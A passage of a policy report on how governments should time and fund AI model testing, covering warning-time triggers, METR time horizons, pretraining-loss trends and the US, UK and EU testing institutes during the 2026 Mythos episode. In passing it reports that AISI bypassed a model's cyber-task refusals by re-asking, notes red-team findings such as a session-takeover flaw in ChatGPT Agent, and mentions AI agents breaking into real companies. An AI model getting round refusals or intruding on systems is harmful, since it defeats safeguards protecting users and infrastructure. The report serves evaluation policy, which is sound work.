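|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring team | None | Start now | A few months |
| First stage | Developers' safety reports | A leading developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability in one of its models | 6 to 12 months |
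| Full build | Length of tasks that models complete; models left untested for lack of staff | The task length given by the formula, or two leading models untested in a year | 12 months from a good first stage, 18 or more from nothing |
| Compulsory testing | Share of leading models that developers submit before release | One leading developer refuses | One or two years for a new law, weeks if the powers already exist |

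A monitoring team of ten people who read what developers and evaluators publish would cost $3.5 million a year, at IFP's rate of $350,000 per technical employee. This team is no longer enough when public evidence can't show whether a model is dangerous. The first stage is no longer enough when its team can't keep up with new models, or when a test requires a secure site that the team can't borrow. Even a full centre can't do its job unless developers let it test their models.

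A government doesn't have to take these steps in order. It could move straight from monitoring to compulsory testing by licensed private evaluators. But some choices are harder to change later than others. A government that has relied entirely on private evaluators without security clearances would need many months before it could start tests involving secret data. One that built a secure site before obtaining access to models could end up with none to test there.

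The triggers for the first stage and for compulsory testing have already occurred in at least one country. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make bioweapons, and in September 2026 it declined to submit its latest model to AISI. A government that adopted this pathway today would therefore already have overdue steps to take.

### What four to seven months allow

A direct test of the warning-time rule is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI now puts this delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10, and describes it as "preparation time" for defenders.

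The next table compares the newer figure with four possible responses. The decision times and the time for enlarging contracts are assumptions.

| Response to the closed model's result | Decision and build time | Ready before open-weight models catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Full build from nothing | 6 + 18 = 24 months | No, 17 to 20 months late |
| Full build from a good first stage | 6 + 12 = 18 months | No, 11 to 14 months late |
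| The same, with money approved in advance | 12 months | No, 5 to 8 months late |
| Larger contracts with cleared evaluators, with money approved in advance | 1 to 2 months | Yes |

All three building projects would have been at least two months late even under the older, longer gap between closed models and their open-weight equivalents. The narrower gap mainly hurts network defenders, who now have two or three months less to prepare. When a closed model demonstrates a dangerous capability, a government can sensibly respond with patching, extra contracts and rented computing. But if it waits until then to start building, it won't finish before the open-weight equivalent is released.

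The real delay may be slightly shorter than AISI's figure. AISI did not optimize its setup for the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals just by asking again.

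The gap also depends on what testers measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap in general performance at four to eight months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

For biology, a laboratory trial in which novices succeed with an AI's help would be stronger evidence than a written test, but the 2025 trial took more than a year, so waiting for one could use up the warning time. Written tests give an earlier signal, which has already arrived. AISI finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Governments that want time to prepare for biological threats will have to act on this weaker evidence.

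### How well task length works as a signpost

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of software task (timed by how long it takes a human expert) at which a model succeeds half the time. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, a trend steady enough to base a trigger on.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, used the trend in January 2026 to forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was about 40. By early March this looked too low, as Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The leading model in January had a time horizon of about five hours, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, had one of about 12.

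The uncertainty around the new figure is a bigger problem for anyone setting a trigger. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. If the doubling time is six months, that range covers almost two years of progress. An official with a trigger at 20 hours couldn't have said whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about seven months of progress at a six-month doubling time. This error matters a great deal if officials set the trigger on METR's scale but define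 danger by what a real attacker could do. It matters less if they define both on METR's scale, because the error then shifts both.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In Naam's comparison, extrapolated METR time horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

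If Naam is right, a trigger based on benchmarks will fire long before models can do the same work in practice. At a six-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is about two and a half years. That could help a government that needs two years of warning if the gap stayed constant, but Naam finds that it's growing, so officials couldn't rely on a fixed allowance for it.

### A sudden break in pretraining loss

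Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then teach it to solve problems or follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same measure on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures in November and proposed that developers use the measure for shared safety standards.

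*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed those figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

This looks like a signal that should make a government speed up its plans, but one that had watched only this indicator would have seen very little progress in the preceding years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, including the ones that produced reasoning models.

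People also disagree about what the break means. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caused the break by applying two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. If gw is right, the decline may slow again once OpenAI has caught up, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the decline could continue or get faster.

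Broader measures do not settle the question. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break. METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use extra output. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that an earlier acceleration, when reasoning models appeared, was also uneven. Progress sped up on other measures but not on an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

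The timing may matter most. The break came in February, but the public didn't learn of it until November. OpenAI itself needed some months to see it, because nobody could have identified it from a single model. Even so, a government that relied on published figures would have lost nine months, which is half the time it takes to build a full test centre.

### Who produces the signals

Unlike the Environment Agency, which can read its own tide gauges, a government without its own tests depends on evaluators and developers for signals about AI.

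As of mid-2026, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, although AISI counted the model's results among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every notable model. Mengesha warns that without continuous funding, indicators turn into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. A government should therefore fund its monitoring team permanently rather than make that funding depend on a trigger.

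The government could also treat missing information as a trigger. It would start the next step if the best available test could no longer measure the leading models, or if nobody independent had tested one of them within three months of release. METR's warning in May that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours would have met the first condition.

Developers hold evidence that no outside test can replace. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the information could help other developers move faster. Pachocki likewise acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

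There has been some progress. On 4 December, less than two weeks after OpenAI published its figures, Kaplan (2026) responded by releasing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But both companies chose to publish and could stop. A government might do better to ask developers for a few agreed figures in confidence every month. Developers would risk less than they do by publishing, and officials would not have to wait for a company to choose to publish.

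### How many false alarms are too many?

A more sensitive trigger gives more warning but also more false alarms. In the running example, a government with a first stage in place pays 80 units to expand and gains 300 if the capability is near. Expanding is worthwhile if more than 27% of alarms are correct (80 divided by 300), so the government could accept almost three false alarms for every real one.

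Legislators may lose patience with false alarms. Suppose one alarm in three is correct, the government dismisses the extra staff after each false alarm, and legislators refuse to fund another expansion after two. The chance that the first two alarms are both false is 44% (two-thirds squared). Legislators would then refuse to fund an expansion when a real alarm came, even though each earlier expansion was reasonable at the time.

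Mengesha describes the same danger in company safety policies. False positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed.

Requiring two signals to agree would reduce false alarms but also delay some real ones. The loss figures alone would have fired a trigger in November 2026, whereas a rule that also required a break in ECI or MCI would not have fired. Which rule is better depends on the cost of the response. One signal should be enough to extend a contract with private evaluators, because the government can end it within months. For a secure site, where a mistake could cost well over $100 million, requiring two makes sense, provided that the government has already started the slowest preparations.

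Publishing the expected error rate in advance would also help. A minister who has told legislators that two alarms in three will probably be false is in a better position after the first false alarm than one who promised a reliable warning system.

### Why sea level is the easier problem

Thames planners track an indicator that changes slowly. Even under the higher scenario in Britain's climate projections, the sea in the estuary would rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100, or roughly a centimetre a year. The barrier needs 30 years of lead time, and the planners reviewed the plan after about five years and again, in full, after about ten, a third of that lead time. At the same ratio, a test centre that needs two years of lead time would have a full review every eight months, but AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time in three months.

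Engineers also know what height of water a wall can hold back, but nobody knows how long a task a model must be able to complete before it could help cause a catastrophe. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When participants didn't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among people who would have preferred to cooperate. For the same reason, governments and AI companies could fail to prepare.

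The most fundamental difference is that AI developers can respond to the plan. Building a higher river wall doesn't make the sea rise faster, but limiting pretraining loss could change how companies build AI. Kaplan argues that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, and that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems.

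In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Such a limit might therefore only halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that this may not hold for closed models, especially if companies put all their effort into other methods.

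A company has little reason to manipulate its figures if a trigger only leads a government to hire more evaluators, but much more reason if the trigger makes testing compulsory. Officials should therefore base later steps, such as compulsory testing, on evidence they can check themselves, and use developers' own figures mainly for early steps, such as hiring.

But the same responsiveness lets governments ask developers to wait, an option flood planners don't have. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. If companies kept to such limits, governments would have more warning time. However, a company outside the agreement could publish an open-weight model at any moment, so a government shouldn't count on the extra time until the most capable developers have joined.

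### Can a government bind itself to act?

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a particular condition is met. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such policies, which call for tighter safeguards when a model reaches a given level of capability. Mengesha says these policies have clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to hold back a model if the safeguards are missing.

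It can be hard to tell whether a condition has been met, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same policy and METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

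METR's best estimate was at the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides, so wording the threshold more carefully would not have settled whether it had been crossed. A commitment also needs a named person or body to decide doubtful cases, and a rule for what to do in the meantime. Under Anthropic's policy, the company judges itself. A government's trigger would work better if an independent panel had to decide by a fixed deadline, and the prepared action went ahead if the panel missed it.

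Companies can also weaken their commitments. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The bonds Mengesha proposes might hold companies to their triggers, but they would not bind a government, because a government that forfeited a bond would be paying itself.

There seems to be no published scheme for funding AI tests automatically when a trigger is met, but governments do let some other spending rise without a new vote. In the United States, for example, extra weeks of unemployment benefit become available in a state once unemployment there passes levels set in law. The unemployment rate is a better trigger than most AI indicators, because a public agency calculates it every month by a settled method. A law that funded AI tests this way would not be an absolute guarantee, since a later legislature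 could generally repeal it.

For a test centre, a legislature could set aside the money for the full build now and release it only when the panel confirms that the trigger has been met. In the running example, each month of delay costs about 8 units if the capability is near, so removing six months of decision time would save about 48 units, nearly half the cost of the full build. Finance ministries may object to reserving money that the government may never spend. A weaker law could instead require a vote on the money within 30 days of the trigger, so that legislators could still refuse but would have to do so publicly.

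## What happened where governments built capacity early, and where they built late?

The United Kingdom and the United States both announced institutes for testing AI models in November 2023, in the week of the first international AI safety summit. Britain kept enlarging its institute, while the American one stayed small. Because the two governments started at the same time, comparing them is more useful for judging the effects of expanding an institute than the effects of starting early.

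### Two institutes that began together

Britain turned its existing AI taskforce, which it had funded with £100 million that spring, into the institute that became AISI. AISI published its first test results, for five models, in May 2024, and by 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is roughly £60 million a year, about eight times the $10 million that Congress appropriated for the US centre in fiscal 2026.

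The American institute grew out of an executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had much less money than its British counterpart, but in November 2024 the two published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them test before release.

Both institutes have also found flaws that a developer then fixed. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the US centre had found a way to take over a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, a tool that operates a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. There seems to be no public case in which either institute's results stopped a release.

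The third case in the table, the European Union's AI Office, acquired legal powers first and testers later.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Money | Roughly £60 million a year, with an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | €9 million for outside technical help, besides the office's own staff |
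| First useful test | Published results in May 2024 | Joint pre-release test, published in November 2024 | Contractor for biological and similar threats chosen in February 2026 |
| Power over releases | None of its own | Informal pressure, which the White House used in June 2026 | Fines and market restrictions under the AI Act |

The European office needed about two years from its founding to choose the contractor for its most sensitive tests. The AI Act as passed did not let the European Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so the delay may have done little harm. It is too soon to know whether the office's tests will change what companies do.

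### An American first stage that did not grow

The US centre's $15 million consisted of the $10 million appropriation and about half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP says the loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026.

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations. IFP points out that officials prepared these figures before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

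NIST would use the money to add 34 posts, including two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. It expects vacancies to leave a quarter of the salary money for these posts unspent in the first year. Salaries and benefits would take up only about $5 million of the increase, and much of the rest would pay for research contracts, equipment and other services. The highest salary among the new posts is $169,279, only about 3% more than that of the best-paid evaluation post in the 2025 request.

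NIST also forecast that the centre would publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. By 2031 the numbers would be 12 and five. This is an unusually clear target, but it excludes confidential work and gives the centre no reason to prefer one important test to two trivial ones.

Congress has not settled the budget. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text for the Commerce Department as a draft for the committee to debate and amend. The opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms, without singling out the centre. The House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The centre would have to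 compete with the rest of NIST for that money.

Meanwhile, the government is running on a temporary spending law, which expires on 11 December according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's spending rate and stop them from starting new programmes. The loan has also ended, so unless the centre has found money elsewhere, it may have less to spend now than when Anthropic announced Mythos.

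The House bill to put the centre into law will also lapse if it has not passed by early January, when Democrats take over the majority, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a wider draft that would combine the centre's legal status with limits on state AI laws. That could attract more supporters, but it also ties a fairly uncontroversial office to one of the most contested questions in American AI policy.

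The administration didn't have to wait for Congress. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's research account of roughly $1.1 billion is flexible, and the $16 million increase would be about 2% of that. NIST would have had to take the money from other research, but the sum is small enough to suggest that priorities held the centre back more than a lack of legal authority to spend did.

These dates also give a rough measure of how long governments take to decide, which is an input to the warning-time rule. Britain announced its extra £120 million about six months after Mythos. The United States has gone almost eight months without increasing its centre's regular budget. The earlier assumption that a government would take six months to decide on a full build may therefore be optimistic, even after an obvious signal.

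### The Mythos episode

According to IFP, the US government had more than a year of warning that AI models were approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it did not release the model to the public because of safety concerns. Companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure.

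The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

The centre that might have advised them lost its new director in April, when the White House removed the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Under a new director, Chris Fall, the centre expanded its testing agreements with developers in early May. The Commerce Department later removed a description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

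By then the White House was "preparing to become a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, one of President Trump's economic advisers, suggested that developers should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. After Silicon Valley's allies objected, the president signed a milder executive order on 2 June that asked developers to share models voluntarily.

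Less than two weeks later, the administration banned worldwide access to Mythos. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say it also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model, but press reports at the time described a request to stagger the release. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

The voluntary arrangements still had a large gap. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models for review. Meta's absence was particularly important because it has published the weights of many of its earlier models.

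At the start of August a White House official said that the government had finished its framework for testing models' hacking abilities by the deadline in the June order. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, adds that this came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The order came two months after Mythos, and the framework took two more. A month later the government still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether it contains good tests.

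### What a larger centre could have changed

Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government imposed the June ban on Mythos because of a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in many openly available models. A larger centre could have checked Anthropic's claim by trying to reproduce the problem in those models. A competent team with suitable test environments might have done this in days. If Anthropic was right, the ban withheld a useful tool from defenders while attackers could still exploit the same weakness elsewhere. Otherwise, officials would have had much better grounds for the ban.

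It could also have had a cyber standard ready in April. Officials would still have had to decide how much risk to accept, but they could have started from a measurement instead of companies' warnings. Such a measurement was possible, since Mythos completed one of AISI's simulated networks that same month.

Governments with more capacity would probably still not have predicted the jump. AISI had years of measurements and a much larger budget, and Mythos still exceeded the trend in those measurements. More evaluators also would not have eased the shortage of computing power, which officials gave as one important reason when the White House reportedly held up access to Mythos for a wider range of companies.

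The political disputes would also have remained. Members of the administration disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all, its legal authority over releases was contested, and its relations with Anthropic were poor. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect passing the government's review may have depended at least as much on good relations as on safety. Test results would have made arbitrary decisions easier to criticise, but only if somebody outside the administration could see the results.

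### Limits on publishing and on access

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while officials carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. The framework was ready in August, but ABC News reported in November that the centre was still not publishing. Before halting publication, the administration had asked Congress for $5 million towards research and published evaluations.

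Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected that same month in a public letter asking the White House to let the centre publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's public work had shown how Chinese models compare with American ones and had exposed security flaws.

Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a detailed cyber evaluation can help attackers. A government could still publish which models it tested, what kinds of ability it looked for and whether it found them. If the US government doesn't publish even that much, other governments can't learn from its tests, and developers can't easily find mistakes in them.

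The centre's official purpose has changed along with its name. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Obernolte's bill would rename it again. The June order gave the classified cyber tests to the security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check those tests, because these centres don't depend on developers for money.

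Britain's institute had the money to expand, but money could not guarantee access to new models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives this explanation: "Because they're American companies".

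The security argument has some force. If a model can find flaws in American government systems, Washington has a reason to patch them before more people get access. But a British test could run alongside the American one, and a second team might find something the first missed. Making Britain wait reduces the time it has to prepare, and if the American review lasts until release, Britain gets no pre-release test.

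*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic's decision not to submit a model was its second refusal within a month. In the same weeks, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident with its AI agents. The best-funded institute of its kind therefore had trouble with access to models and with its testing systems at the same time.

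On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its request. The *Straits Times* describes the change as giving American developers more freedom to cooperate with Britain, but they still don't have to. The dispute lasted less than three weeks in public, but a government can't plan its testing on the assumption that the next one will be as short.

### What two or three cases can establish

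These cases don't support an estimate of how much Britain's higher spending improved its institute, because the countries differ in too many other ways. That makes them a weak basis for advising other governments to spend more.

Most of the leading developers are American. US officials can ask for access to a model and expect a response, whereas Britain's AISI has to persuade companies that its tests are worth their time. Britain may have spent heavily because it had little power over the developers, in which case comparing budgets with results mixes up cause and effect.

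The effects of politics are just as hard to separate from those of capacity. The US centre has worked under two presidents with opposing views on AI safety. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the Trump administration for gutting agencies and being open to outside interests. With $84 million a year, the amount IFP thinks it needs, the centre might have resisted political pressure better, but it might also have attracted more of it.

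The public figures for the American civilian centre may understate the country's capacity, because the National Security Agency has a leading role in the classified tests and nobody outside the government knows how much it spends on them. The British and American institutes have also worked together, so each may owe some of its achievements to the other's help.

A few cases can still disprove general claims. The joint test in 2024 suggests that a government can do useful work without a huge budget. The dispute over access shows that even a good institute won't always get to see the models. The American budget since April shows that a government won't always expand once the danger is clear, although the whole case for a first stage assumes that it will. One failure doesn't show how often governments fail in this way, but a finance minister who promises to expand later should have to explain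 why their government will do so when the American one didn't.

### Should a government without AI developers spend as much?

A government with no leading developers in its territory usually has less influence over a release, so it can do less with a test result. In the earlier example, a perfect test was worth 14 units to a government that could delay a release and 4.75 to one that could only warn network defenders, about a third as much.

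The earlier illustrative formula for the best testing budget can express this difference in money. In the table, the yearly loss that testing could prevent falls to about a third for governments that can only warn.

| Preventable loss if the government could influence releases | Best yearly budget with influence | Best yearly budget if it can only warn |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $150 million | $96 million |
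| $150 million | $55 million | About $1 million |

On these invented numbers, a large country without AI developers should still spend nearly two-thirds as much on testing as one that has them. A small country should do almost none of its own testing, because it has little to lose compared with the fixed cost of building tests, and its weak position with developers removes most of the remaining benefit.

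The formula also gives a reason to doubt the argument that the United States should spend the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, which IFP calculates would be $850 million a year. A test of a given model costs about the same in either country. If the United States had eight times as much to lose, roughly the ratio of the two economies, its best budget under the formula would be only about $104 million above Britain's.

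A big market can give a government leverage over AI developers even if none are based there. Companies want to sell in the European Union, so the AI Office can threaten to keep a model out. Few countries could do this alone, since a developer might leave. The rest could pool their money in a shared institute, or pay an existing one to test for threats that matter to them, such as attacks on a particular kind of power grid. But countries that had paid AISI to do this would have lost access in September along with Britain.

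Any government can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as it likes without anyone's permission. The results come too late to stop the release, but this work is a sensible speciality for countries that developers tend to ignore.

Such countries may get more from spending on defences that work no matter who tests the models. Britain seems to be moving this way. Its October 2026 package of roughly £600 million includes an extra £120 million for AISI (Collins, 2026, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the extra AISI money at $161 million, more than the $120 million that Obernolte's bill would authorise for the American centre over six years.

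Britain is putting £165 million into biosecurity, with £100 million for the new laboratory and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. It is putting another £130 million into new projects to protect infrastructure and the wider economy from cyber attack. Together, this is about two and a half times the new money going to its testing institute. A vaccine or a power station with patched software will still be useful if British testers get the next American model late.
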